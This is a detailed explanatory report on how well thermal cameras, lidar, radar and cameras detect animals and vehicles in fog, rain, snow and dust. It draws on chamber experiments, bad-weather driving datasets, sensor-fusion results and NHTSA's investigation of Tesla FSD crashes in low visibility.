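Thermal cameras record the heat radiation that objects emit, at wavelengths of around 0.01 millimetres, so they work without daylight or headlights. How well they detect an animal depends on the temperature difference between its surface and the background. A surface at 20 °C emits about 7% more heat radiation than one at 15 °C, a difference that a thermal camera detects easily.

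A thermal camera detects a large animal most easily against cold vegetation on a clear night. Thick fur insulates, so its outer surface can be close to air temperature, though the face and legs usually remain brighter. After a hot day, the road may be as warm as the animal or warmer, and the contrast can disappear or reverse. A detector that finds moose reliably on a Swedish winter night may therefore have more trouble with kangaroos on a summer evening in inland Australia, even if it was trained on images of both.

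Rain weakens thermal images by cooling animals' fur and evening out temperatures in the scene. Fog also weakens them, because many of its droplets are about as large as the wavelength of the infrared radiation the cameras detect, though fog with very small droplets has less effect. Ordinary glass blocks this radiation, so thermal cameras must sit outside the windscreen, where they are exposed to dirt. Like ordinary cameras, they do not measure distance directly.

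*REHEARSE-3D* (Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues, 2025) describes a rain experiment that included a thermal camera by day and by night. The researchers labelled only the lidar and radar data, so they give no detection rates for the thermal images.

### Dust, spray, snow and dirty sensors

Dust scatters light much as fog does, but its grains are far smaller than a radar wavelength, so it affects radar less. *Vehicle Autonomy to Ecosystem Intelligence*, a review of automation in surface mining, describes trials with a lidar and a 77 GHz radar side by side on haul trucks, in which the radar's range and number of measurements remained stable. Dust clouds behind vehicles on unsealed roads also interfere with lidars and cameras. Lidar makers can adapt their sensors to dust. One company sold a version for combine harvesters with a modified lens and a tinted cover, which reduced false detections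 nearby but also cut the maximum rated range from 200 metres to 120.

Spray from a truck forms a cloud that moves with the traffic. A lidar may record the cloud as a solid object behind the truck, while a camera can lose sight of the truck and get a wet lens. Radar mostly passes through the spray. On a wet road, a lidar pulse that arrives at a shallow angle can reflect forwards instead of back to the sensor. The software then receives fewer of the road-surface points it uses to separate obstacles from the ground. Cameras record reflections of headlights on the wet road and may lose the contrast of lane markings.

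Falling snow produces scattered lidar points and streaks in camera images. Snow on the ground hides road markings but can help a camera detect a dark animal. Dry snow absorbs little of the radar signal because ice absorbs much less than liquid water, so snow that collects and melts on the radar's cover is a greater danger.

Based on the ITU's values for how water responds to radio waves, an even film of water a tenth of a millimetre thick on the radar's cover lets through only about a quarter of a 77 GHz signal. After two passes through the film, about 6% remains, compared with 24% after 100 metres of rain at 100 millimetres an hour. In practice, the loss is usually smaller because water tends to form separate drops, and coatings and heaters help to clear them. Loss from water on surfaces may still explain why radar echoes at Cardington kept weakening during a night of fog although visibility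 stayed about the same. Smith and colleagues attribute the weakening to water that built up on the sensor and the targets.

They found a similar effect with the camera. Heavy rain blurred the image, but lighter rain later that morning, at less than 7 millimetres an hour, sometimes blurred it more because drops had settled on the window of the camera housing. All three kinds of sensor needed time to recover after heavy rain, so a forecast of light rain, or of a dry hour after a storm, does not guarantee clear images.

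### Fog and rain chambers

In *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019), Daimler engineers Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter tested four lidars in a French fog chamber. They varied the fog while a person moved panels half a metre square away from the sensors. When visibility was below 40 metres, the lidars' range was under 25 metres even for a panel that reflected 90% of the light.

The attenuation formula comes close to this result. Two of the lidars had a rated range of 120 metres for a target that reflects 80%, or about 127 metres for the 90% panel. At a visibility of 40 metres, the formula reduces this to 23 metres. Three of the four lidars also had ranges within half a metre of each other, as expected if fog affects range more than the strength of the laser does.

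Adjusting the settings and using several returns per pulse increased detection range by only a few metres. One lidar with automatic laser power control averaged level 5 of 7 in bad weather, possibly because strong backscatter caused it to reduce power. At a visibility of around 13 metres, fog with small droplets impaired all the sensors more than fog with large ones, so visibility alone does not determine how well a lidar works.

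Bijelic and colleagues regard their ranges as an upper limit because the wet panels faced the sensors and could reflect light like mirrors. Animal fur does not reflect light this way. Working in the same chamber, Li, Duthon and colleagues trained a model to predict the lowest visibility at which a lidar can still measure the distance to a target (*What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, 2020).

Later figures are similar. *MVDFusion* cites a range of 15 metres for an older lidar when a is 0.08 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of 37 metres. In *Reading the Fog*, Lee (2026) used recordings from vehicles in much denser fog to estimate a at 0.21 to 0.22 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 14 metres, and the lidar's maximum range at 17 to 19 metres. The lidar could therefore detect some objects beyond the visibility limit, which fits the earlier calculation that the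 sensor with less of its signal remaining does not necessarily fail first.

A longer wavelength may help lidar work in mist, but the evidence is from the laboratory. *Metrology-grade mid-infrared spectroscopy for multi-dimensional perception* (2026) compared two lidars of equal power in artificial mist. Noise completely obscured the image at 1.55 micrometres, while the lidar at 3.56 micrometres measured the shape of a steel target. The target was only 1.62 metres away, so the result is weak evidence that such a lidar would detect an animal on a highway.

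Raisuddin and colleagues used sprinklers on an outdoor track to produce rain of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres an hour, and recorded people, bicycles and cars in it with radar, cameras and a lidar with 256 scan lines. The recordings are mainly for training and testing software that removes raindrops from lidar and radar data. *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation* compared rain of 10 to 40 millimetres an hour with fog at visibilities of 150 to 50 metres on a test road. Lidar detection got worse as the weather became more severe and the distance increased.

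### What artificial weather leaves out

The French chamber is 30 metres long and two metres high, according to *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019). It is too short to place an animal at the distance where a car on a country road would have to start braking. The chamber's walls can also reflect radar waves and distort the measurement.

Sprinklers have a similar limit. The heaviest rain in the experiment by Raisuddin and colleagues covered at most 28 metres. The ITU formula predicts a radar loss of only one decibel over that distance and back, which is too small to show how the radar would perform through 100 metres of such rain. Wind also made the rain uneven. At a nominal 10 millimetres an hour, the actual rate varied between 8 and 14 within 80 metres of the sensors and dropped below 2 further away. Drops from low sprinklers may also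 fall more slowly than natural rain. If so, the air holds more water at the same hourly rate, and the test exaggerates attenuation.

Most chambers produce uniform fog, while real fog often forms patches. Ikeda and colleagues created patches, but only in front of nearby cars, and they acknowledge that natural fog and other objects still need testing. Some experiments also do not separate the effects of fog and distance. *Fusion-Based Semantic Segmentation and 3D Reconstruction Using Radar–LiDAR Point Clouds* uses recordings of people at close range in clear air, further away in light fog and furthest away in dense fog, made without measuring visibility. Either fog or distance could therefore cause a drop in detection.

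Simulated weather can omit important effects on sensors. *FogDrive* leaves its radar data unchanged because droplets in the air hardly weaken the signal. Its training data therefore lacks the gradual signal loss that a wet radar cover caused at Cardington. Data collected in natural weather also has gaps. The Cardington sensors stood still in a grass field, with no truck spray or mud, and recorded little snow.

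Even at such a site, weather measurements predict sensor performance poorly. Five instruments measured raindrops across an area about 250 metres long, yet the uncertainty in the one-minute rain rate reached about 20 millimetres an hour in the heaviest rain. A car relying on weather reports would have far less precise data, so a limit in its operational design domain, such as a maximum rain rate, would need a large safety margin. Smith and colleagues suggest that the car could instead use its own sensor data to judge how well it can detect objects. Lee's method does this for lidar by using the fog's backscatter. In his test recordings, its estimates of the distance at which the lidar first detected an object were off by about two metres on average.

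## Detection measured on drives in bad weather

The Cardington measurements show how much signal a sensor still receives in fog or rain. Recorded drives test the sensors on a moving car, with water and snow on their covers, together with the software that finds objects in the data. That software may still find a truck when half the lidar points are lost, yet miss a pedestrian when only a few are.

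Scores from drives in bad weather also depend on traffic. Fewer people are on the road, and cars keep further apart, so cars block each other from view less often. A detector's score can therefore rise in fog because the scenes are easier. Comparing several detectors on the same recordings is more reliable than comparing one detector's scores in different weather.

### Labels for objects that a sensor missed

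Most of the evidence comes from two collections of recorded drives. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) recorded theirs in northern Europe for *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, and Paek, Kong and Wijaya (2022) recorded theirs in South Korea for *K-Radar*. Before a detector can be scored on such recordings, people have to mark where the objects were. They usually draw 3D boxes around groups of lidar points, but sleet or fog can remove those points. If the labellers mark only what the lidar recorded, the cars it missed are left out of the test, and the lidar's score is too high.

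For K-Radar, the labellers laid a radar image over the lidar points. Where a car had left no lidar points, they placed its box using the radar image and video from a dashboard camera. They identified the vehicle type from the video and gave the box a preset height for that type. The test therefore includes cars that the lidar missed, but it may favour radar because the labellers positioned some boxes using radar echoes. Cars that appeared in none of these sources are still missing from the labels.

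In the northern European recordings, the 3D labels mark any car with fewer than five lidar points to be ignored in scoring, according to *SAMFusion* (2025), which describes a newer detector tested on these recordings. This removes many of the hardest cases. The pedestrian labels are meant to be complete, so the pedestrian scores are more informative about difficult conditions.

### Training in clear weather and testing in fog

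Bijelic also led the fog chamber tests of lidars. For this study, finalised in 2020, the team drove 10,000 kilometres through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019. The car had two colour cameras, two lidars, a 77 GHz radar, a thermal camera and a gated camera. A gated camera emits a flash of infrared laser light and starts recording only after a short delay. Light scattered back by fog near the car arrives before recording starts, so most of it does not appear in the image.

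The researchers labelled every hundredth frame, which gave about 5,500 frames in clear weather, 4,000 in snow or rain, 1,000 in light fog (visibility below one kilometre) and 1,000 in dense fog (below 100 metres). They trained their detectors only on the clear frames, which included night scenes, and tested them in other places. The experiment therefore measures how well a detector handles weather absent from its training data.

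Their fusion method weights each sensor by how much information its data seem to carry. It arranges the data from every sensor as an image from the camera's viewpoint and divides each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For each patch it computes the entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness level i. If all 256 pixels have the same brightness, the entropy is 0. If half have one level and half another, it is 1 bit, and if every pixel has a different level, it is 8 bits. Fog makes a camera image more uniform and leaves gaps in the lidar data, so the entropy of both falls. The network converts the entropy into factors between 0 and 1 and multiplies each sensor's features by them. During training, the researchers also switched off sensors at random so that the network learned to work without them.

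Entropy measures the variety in an image patch, not accuracy. Snowflakes and noise can also add variety, so a high value does not guarantee that the patch contains anything useful.

The table shows average precision for cars of moderate difficulty. The three fusion methods all use the camera, gated camera, lidar and radar.

| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
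| Camera only | 75.8% | 78.5% | 78.3% | 74.4% |
| Lidar only | 57.3% | 54.8% | 25.2% | 52.3% |
| Radar only | 8.5% | 13.2% | 13.6% | 11.0% |
| Fusion just before the output | 78.0% | 78.7% | 68.5% | 75.3% |
| Fusion throughout the network | 80.3% | 81.1% | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| Fusion throughout, weighted by entropy | 85.6% | 88.0% | 81.5% | 83.7% |

The lidar detector's score fell by more than half in dense fog, as attenuation and backscatter would suggest. The camera detector scored slightly higher in dense fog than in clear air, so the foggy scenes must have been easier. Fusion just before the output scored almost ten points lower in dense fog than the camera alone, although it used the same camera images. Fusion weighted by entropy outscored the camera in all four kinds of weather, but the two were practically equal for the easiest cars in dense fog, at 87.7% and 87.9%.

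These detectors draw two-dimensional boxes in the camera image, so the scores do not show whether a detector measured the distance to a car correctly.

*SAMFusion* reports newer scores for 3D boxes on the same collection. It uses the same four kinds of sensor and gives lidar more weight close to the car and radar more weight further away. In fog, its average precision for pedestrians was 83.2% within 30 metres, 67.0% from 30 to 50 metres and 34.3% from 50 to 80 metres. The best competing method with only camera and lidar scored 17.1% in the furthest band. That band matters most on a country road, because a car travelling at 100 km/h has to start braking while the pedestrian is still in it. The test was lenient about position, since a predicted box had to overlap a pedestrian's real box by only 10%.

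The 2025 detector had an advantage over the earlier ones because its training must have included bad weather. Its training set contained 10,046 frames, but the collection has only about 5,500 clear frames from the road. Its scores therefore show how well a detector can do in kinds of weather it has trained on.

### Radar and lidar in sleet and heavy snow

K-Radar contains 35,000 frames. Most of its bad-weather data comes from Gangwon, South Korea's snowiest province. Its 4D radar measures an object's height as well as its distance, direction and relative speed. Older car radars usually do not measure height, so they have trouble telling a car from a bridge or a manhole cover.

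In 2022 Paek and colleagues compared a radar detector with a lidar detector of similar structure. The two performed about equally well in clear weather, but the lidar detector's score fell by more than half in sleet. Most of this loss seems to have come from sleet freezing on the lidar's cover rather than from sleet in the air. After five minutes of driving in heavy snow, so much snow had built up on the front of the sensors that the lidar and the front camera recorded little of the road ahead. In rain, the water ran off the cover and the lidar kept working.

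*Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) reports scores that change this assessment. The table gives average precision for detecting saloon cars in 3D, where a predicted box must overlap the real one by at least 30% to count as correct.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, 2022 paper | 49.9% | 52.8% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
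| Lidar, 2022 paper | 52.3% | 42.2% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Radar, 2025 paper | 37.6% | 41.2% | 49.1% | 43.1% |
| Lidar, 2025 paper | 73.1% | 84.8% | 53.4% | 52.9% |
| Lidar and radar, 2025 paper | 86.6% | 90.7% | 80.0% | 77.5% |
| Lidar, radar and camera, 2025 paper | 87.0% | 90.7% | 80.0% | 77.4% |

With a different detector, lidar scored higher than radar even in sleet and heavy snow. Radar's score in clear weather also fell by 12 points between the two papers, so they are not strictly comparable, but the results within the 2025 paper still cast doubt on the claim that radar is simply the better sensor in snow. Results were mixed on a wider strip of road. In heavy snow there, radar was slightly ahead for saloon cars (56.5% against 54.5%) and clearly ahead for buses and trucks (51.2% against 37.8%).

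Combining the two sensors helped far more than replacing one with the other. In sleet, lidar and radar together scored 80.0%, about 27 points more than lidar alone. Paek and Kong's network converts each sensor's data about a patch of ground into a common format, then learns how much weight to give each sensor there. They trained it on all seven combinations of the three sensors, so it can keep working if one or two of them fail.

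These seem to be the best published scores on K-Radar. With a required overlap of 50%, the system with all three sensors scored 73.6% over all weather and 66.4% in heavy snow. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) added a camera to L4DR, an earlier lidar-radar detector, and raised its score from 53.5% to 57.4%. They did not compare it with Paek and Kong's system, but both papers report 53.5% for the original L4DR, so the two sets of scores are probably comparable.

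The snow results are based on little driving. K-Radar's seven recordings in heavy snow total 3,753 frames, or just over six minutes at the sensors' rate of ten frames a second. The standard test covers only a strip 12.8 metres wide and 72 metres long in front of the car, so it would miss an animal running towards the road from ten metres to the side. Some of the fog recordings come from a car at the roadside, which may help explain why several detectors scored higher in fog than in clear weather.

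K-Radar also includes every kind of weather in both its training and test data. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many evaluations share this design and seldom test weather that was absent from training. A developer who has recorded only rain and fog therefore cannot tell from these scores how well the detector would work in snow.

### Why lidar can localize a car in a snowstorm

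Other drives suggest that snow affects lidar less than the 2022 results imply. *Boreas* (2022) is a collection of repeated drives along one route in sun, rain and snow and in different seasons, recorded with a 128-beam lidar and a rotating radar. In *Are We Ready for Radar to Replace Lidar in All-Weather Mapping*, Burnett, Wu and colleagues (2022) used these drives to compare how accurately the two sensors could locate the car on a stored map. Lidar was the most accurate even during a snowstorm, which the researchers had not expected. They concluded that earlier work had probably exaggerated how sensitive lidar localization is to moderate rain or snow. Radar was nearly as accurate and used a much smaller map.

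Localization is much easier than detecting an animal. The software has to find only the car's own position and orientation, and it can use every wall, pole and kerb around the car, along with the car's approximate position a moment earlier. Suppose that 10,000 lidar points match the map and that snow removes 80% of them at random. The random error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points, so an error of 2 centimetres becomes about 4.5 centimetres, which is still accurate enough to identify the car's lane. A distant deer that returned ten points in clear air would return about two in this snow, and a filter for snowflakes may well delete them. The deer is also not on the map, and the software may have no earlier position for it.

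Lidar can therefore keep a car accurately in its lane in a snowstorm while failing to detect an animal ahead, so steady driving in snow is weak evidence that the car's detection works well.

### Artificial corruption and real weather

Since bad weather is rare and changes the traffic, some researchers instead use software to corrupt recordings made in clear weather. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five camera-lidar detectors on data with ten kinds of corruption, including weather effects and errors in sensor alignment and timing. A detector's performance depended on the kind of corruption and on how it combined the sensors. According to *MSC-Bench* (2025), Robo3D does something similar for lidar alone. *MSC-Bench* also tests failures of several sensors, for example by removing the images from some of the car's cameras.

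Tests that artificially corrupt clear data make it easier to isolate the cause of a detection failure than real drives do. The same cars are in the same places before and after the corruption, so any drop in the score must come from the corruption and not from the traffic. Researchers also know where every object is, because they labelled the objects in the clear data.

There is little direct evidence on whether artificial corruption ranks detectors in the same order as real weather, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. In K-Radar, ice on the lidar's cover blocked whole sections of the view ahead. A simulation that scatters false points evenly through the air would not reproduce this, and it could favour a detector that removes stray points well but fails without any data from the front. Training on artificial weather has not reliably helped detection in real weather. When Bijelic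 and colleagues adapted their camera detector using clear images that software had altered to resemble bad weather, it scored 77.0% in real dense fog, compared with 78.3% without the altered images.

Detectors can rank differently on two sets of recordings even when both were made in real bad weather. *SAMFusion* reports the best pedestrian scores on the northern European recordings, but Park and colleagues' version of it scored 36.8% on K-Radar, compared with 53.5% for L4DR, which uses no camera. The comparison is not entirely fair, because K-Radar lacks the gated camera images that SAMFusion uses, and Park and colleagues discarded the radar's height data to fit SAMFusion's input format.

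Running the same ten or so detectors on both artificial tests and real drives would show whether the rankings match. Until someone does this, artificial tests are best for finding out why a detector fails, and real drives are best for estimating how well it works.

### When another sensor makes detection worse

Sensor fusion helps most when the sensors fail at different times. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian in 1% of cases. If dense fog causes all the misses, both may fail together in up to 10% of cases, and at 10% the second sensor adds nothing. Snow that covers the whole front of a car causes this kind of shared failure, and more sensors behind the same snow would not help.

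Fusion can also fail while one sensor still works well, if the network has learned to rely on the other. AVOD, an older camera-lidar detector in Bijelic and colleagues' comparison, concentrated during training on regions filled with lidar points. In dense fog it scored 26.3%, about the same as lidar alone, while a camera-only detector scored 78.3%. The two sensors nearly always agree in clear-weather training data, so training on that data doesn't prepare a network for the failure of one of them.

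Adding a camera can also worsen detection in a system built on lidar and radar. Park and colleagues added a camera to two lidar-radar detectors and sorted the K-Radar recordings by how much of the front camera's image was blocked. The table gives the bird's-eye-view scores for L4DR, with a required overlap of 50% between predicted and true boxes.

| Version of L4DR | Clean image | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
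|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and radar only | 77.0% | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| With camera, trained together | 81.5% | 77.5% | 55.6% |
| With camera, weighted by reliability | 80.4% | 82.1% | 59.0% |

The camera improved detection when its image was clean and worsened it when the image was blocked. The other detector's score dropped more, from 38.8% to 25.4% with a fully blocked camera. To prevent this, Park and colleagues labelled whole images as clean or fully blocked and used these labels to train the network to judge how reliable each part of an image was. The system then reduces the weight of unreliable parts to as little as a fifth, which removed nearly all of the loss. When the network had to learn the weights without such labels, L4DR's overall score was 76.4%, compared with 78.6% without weights.

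Contradictory measurements are a related problem. A standard way to combine two distance estimates is to weight each by 1/σ², where σ is its expected error. Suppose the camera estimate for an animal's distance is 65 metres, with an expected error of 10 metres, and the radar estimate is 40 metres, with an expected error of half a metre. The radar estimate gets 400 times the weight, so the combined estimate is 40.1 metres. A simple average would give 52.5 metres, where neither sensor detected anything.

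The weighted method fails if the expected errors are wrong. Suppose that fog causes a false lidar point at 12 metres, but the software still uses the lidar's clear-air error of 10 centimetres. If the camera correctly places another car at 40 metres, with an expected error of 8 metres, the combined distance is 12.0 metres and the self-driving car brakes hard because of the fog. A safer design would first check whether both readings could come from the same object. If they could not, it would treat both distances as possible and slow the car gently while collecting more data.

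### The argument for cameras alone

Supporters of camera-only driving argue that conflicts between sensors cause additional errors. When a camera and a radar disagree, the software has to choose which reading to use, and every rule for choosing has a drawback. Suppose that each sensor detects 90% of animals and raises one false alarm an hour, independently of the other. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an animal, it detects 99% of them but has two false alarms an hour. If it brakes only when both do, false alarms almost disappear, but it detects only 81% of animals, fewer than with the camera alone. On this view, developers would do better to improve the camera system than to add other sensors.

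On drives in dense fog, poorly designed sensor fusion did worse than a camera alone, by about ten points in one case and by 52 in another. Extra sensors also add computing time. Adding a camera to L4DR slowed it from 5.4 to 4.2 frames a second on a single graphics processor, so a car at 100 km/h would travel 6.6 metres between frames instead of 5.2.

But better fusion largely solved the problem. The entropy-weighted version scored about ten points higher than the camera alone in clear weather and three points higher in dense fog, without any training in fog. Paek and Kong's system lost less than two points when they damaged its camera data, and still did slightly better than with lidar and radar alone. A network that can learn which sensor is reliable at the moment does not need one fixed rule for every situation, as the simple example assumes.

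Cameras alone also do less well when the score includes distance. In *SAMFusion*'s comparison, an older detector with a single camera scored 13.3% for cars 30 to 50 metres away by day, and one with two cameras scored 17.2%. A lidar-only detector scored 81.9%. On K-Radar, the camera alone scored 14.8% for saloon cars, compared with 73.0% for lidar.

These camera results probably understate what a company could achieve. Paek and Kong call their camera network a limitation of their system, and they trained it on a small number of clear and overcast recordings. None of these tests included Tesla's software, which uses several cameras and a far larger collection of video. K-Radar's main cameras were also outside the car, where snow could cover them. A camera behind a clean windscreen might have done much better, since the dashboard camera often kept a usable view.

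Training cannot help a camera detect objects that are not visible in its image. In nine K-Radar recordings, snow, rain or fog hid every object from the front camera, yet lidar and radar still reached the 59.0% in the table. A car with only that camera would have to detect the loss of visibility, which is also an issue in the US investigation of Tesla, and then slow down or stop. The drives therefore support the warning about careless fusion, but not the conclusion that a car detects objects better with cameras alone.

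### Animals in bad-weather recordings

None of these scores is for animals. K-Radar labels saloon cars, buses or trucks, pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles, and the published tests on the northern European recordings cover cars and pedestrians. The closest substitute is probably *SAMFusion*'s score of 34.3% for pedestrians 50 to 80 metres away in fog. A moose might be easier to detect because it is larger than a person, but a detector without an animal class might not report it at all.

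Ordinary driving is unlikely to provide recordings of animals in thick fog. Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that thick fog occurs in only 0.01% of typical driving in North America. If a car meets an animal in its path once every 100 hours, regardless of fog, it meets one in thick fog once every million hours. Fog and deer are both common around dawn, so the real interval is probably shorter, but a test drive of a few weeks would still be very unlikely to record even one such encounter.

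## Crashes and service limits on public roads

A fleet of millions of cars will encounter hazards in thick fog that a test drive of a few weeks is unlikely to meet. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into crashes in which Teslas had entered areas of poor visibility while using FSD, the company's camera-based driver assistance. By March 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, and about 3.2 million vehicles. Robotaxis have hit pets, and their operators have restricted service at night and in storms.

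### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA found the first four crashes in reports that its Standing General Order requires companies to file for certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. In one crash the Tesla killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

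The agency first described the problem broadly, as a failure of the system's controls to react appropriately to poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. By then it had narrowed the alleged defect to FSD's degradation detection, the software that judges whether the camera images are still good enough and warns the driver if they aren't. Tesla developed this software in 2021, when it began phasing out radar.

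According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

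The two failures may well have the same cause, because a camera-only car uses the same images to detect vehicles ahead and to judge whether it can see well enough to detect them. If fog or dust hides a truck so completely that the image resembles an empty road, the detector misses the truck and the software that checks for poor visibility may not detect a problem. A radar echo would reveal the truck, but these cars were not using radar.

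The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had received it. The agency has doubts about both versions of the software, and it added six more recent incidents to its list for analysis.

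The number of vehicles under investigation rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 3.2 million in 2026 because the agency included newer model years. The total includes every car equipped with FSD, whether or not the owner uses it, so it indicates how many cars a recall might affect, not how often the system fails.

### How early a warning has to come

At 100 km/h, a car needs about 48 metres to stop once the brakes are fully on. If the driver has to brake and takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the car travels another 42 metres first. A warning therefore has to come at least 90 metres before a stopped vehicle, or just over three seconds before the car would reach it. A driver who has stopped paying close attention may respond more slowly, and every extra second adds 28 metres.

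If fog lets the cameras detect the stopped vehicle only from 50 metres, the warning is due 40 metres before they can detect it. Degradation detection therefore has to recognise from the fog itself, or from the faded look of the road, that the cameras' range has become too short, without waiting for the detector to miss something.

The car could also slow down. At 67 km/h, it needs 50 metres to stop, including the distance travelled during the driver's 1.5-second reaction time, so a driver who began reacting as soon as the vehicle became visible could just stop in time. A system that slowed the car as its range shortened would give the driver more time without depending on an alert. NHTSA has asked Tesla which visibility conditions cause FSD to disengage, and whether the car brakes, slows or steers when it does.

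NHTSA also asks about the alerts, including what testing supported a change Tesla made in 2024. Tesla switched the colour of its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver squinting into a low sun is looking at the road and may miss a silent yellow message on the display. There can still be good reasons to make a warning less intrusive, since drivers learn to ignore one that often appears for no reason.

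NHTSA has also asked how Tesla has reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility since April 2023, and whether the changes made the system miss more real hazards. The software meant to catch the detector's failures faces the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as animal detection. To assess this trade-off, NHTSA requested counts of correct, missed and false detections for two generations of the software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in their training data.

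### "Radar Saves Us"

These questions come from NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 requests. In one, the agency asks for all emails, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. The agency considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

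The title suggests that somebody at Tesla thought radar had prevented crashes or could have done so. But the letter does not describe the document's contents, which could range from a systematic comparison to a few slides about one favourable case. The supporting test records would be far stronger evidence than the title.

Elon Musk publicly gave the opposite account of radar. He wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR", meaning it made the combined signal noisier. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, which quotes him, argues that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. This is broadly right for radar in fog, glare and dust, but wrong for lidar, which can lose most of its range in dense fog.

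Radar would have been well suited to detecting the lead vehicles in these crashes. A car returns a strong echo that fog hardly weakens, and if the car is moving, its speed helps the software distinguish it from signs and guardrails. It is less clear that radar would have detected the pedestrian, because people return a much weaker echo. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any reduced-visibility tests from before and after the company switched to cameras alone. These could be better evidence of whether radar helps than Musk's remark or his critics' general arguments.

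The most useful answers may be those on range. For clear air, fog, smoke and glare, the agency asks Tesla for the maximum distances at which FSD detects and classifies an object, and how accurately it measures relative speed. It also asks how dense the fog was. Anyone could then compare the detection range with the distance a car needs to stop. If Tesla has no such figures, it must explain how it expects performance to differ from that in ideal conditions, and on what basis.

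Tesla had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's 24 information requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and false braking. The requests on detection range were still due in August. The investigation was still open on 6 October.

### Photon counting and confidential answers

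Tesla's main technical response to glare is what it calls direct photon counting. In April 2025 the company described it to investors as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation glare causes in its camera system. Judging by the name, the software appears to use the camera sensor's raw readings instead of a finished picture.

Raw readings could plausibly help in fog and darkness. The deer in dense fog described earlier differed from its background by only four of the image's 256 brightness levels. In raw data with 4,096 levels, the difference would be about 65 levels, so rounding would no longer hide the deer, although noise still might.

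The claim is harder to accept for strong glare. A saturated pixel has no detail left for the software to use, and a shorter exposure loses detail in the dark parts of the scene. Tesla may have found a good compromise, but "eliminates" would still be too strong.

Outsiders cannot check the claim, because Tesla presented its evidence to NHTSA in confidence. Tesla argues in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) that publishing its July 2025 presentation on photon counting would cause it substantial competitive harm. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla also requested confidentiality for all of another response, so there is no public version. A later request covers data on 22 reported incidents, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight.

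Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because raw test data and details of camera hardware could help a competitor. There is less reason to withhold the distance at which a car detects a stopped truck in fog, because the driver needs it to decide when to take over. If Tesla treats its answers to the July letter like its earlier ones, the public may learn the detection ranges only if NHTSA publishes them in its findings.

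### What Tesla tells drivers

Drivers remain responsible when using FSD, so its safety in fog depends partly on whether they understand its limits. Tesla's manual warns about fog, low sun and rain, but NHTSA's letter lists public statements that conflict with these warnings. Tesla wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a claim that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The agency asked whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has.

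In 2025 Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, objected to a function that prompted drivers who seemed drowsy to switch FSD on. She wrote that it could encourage overreliance on a system that needs an attentive driver at all times. This is especially dangerous in poor visibility, because a drowsy driver would need to take over when the cameras fail.

Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to early-access users in November 2026. Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* reports that the new version is supposed to be better at detecting small animals, debris and deep puddles and to adapt its speed to bad weather, and that Tesla plans a wider release in December. Tesla trained the software's image-processing network on millions of internet videos and also uses the network in its robotaxis. Such videos probably contain many more kinds of animal than recordings of ordinary drives, though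 few show an animal from a car at braking distance.

Tesla claims that FSD version 15 reduces critical driver interventions 25-fold, but Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company gives no baseline. The claim could mean going from one intervention in 1,000 kilometres to one in 25,000, or from one in 100,000 to one in 2.5 million.

The average could also hide a lack of progress in fog. Suppose that two of every 100 critical interventions happened in fog. If the new version prevented neither of these but cut the other 98 to two, the total would fall from 100 to four, a 25-fold improvement. Half of the remaining interventions would then be in fog.

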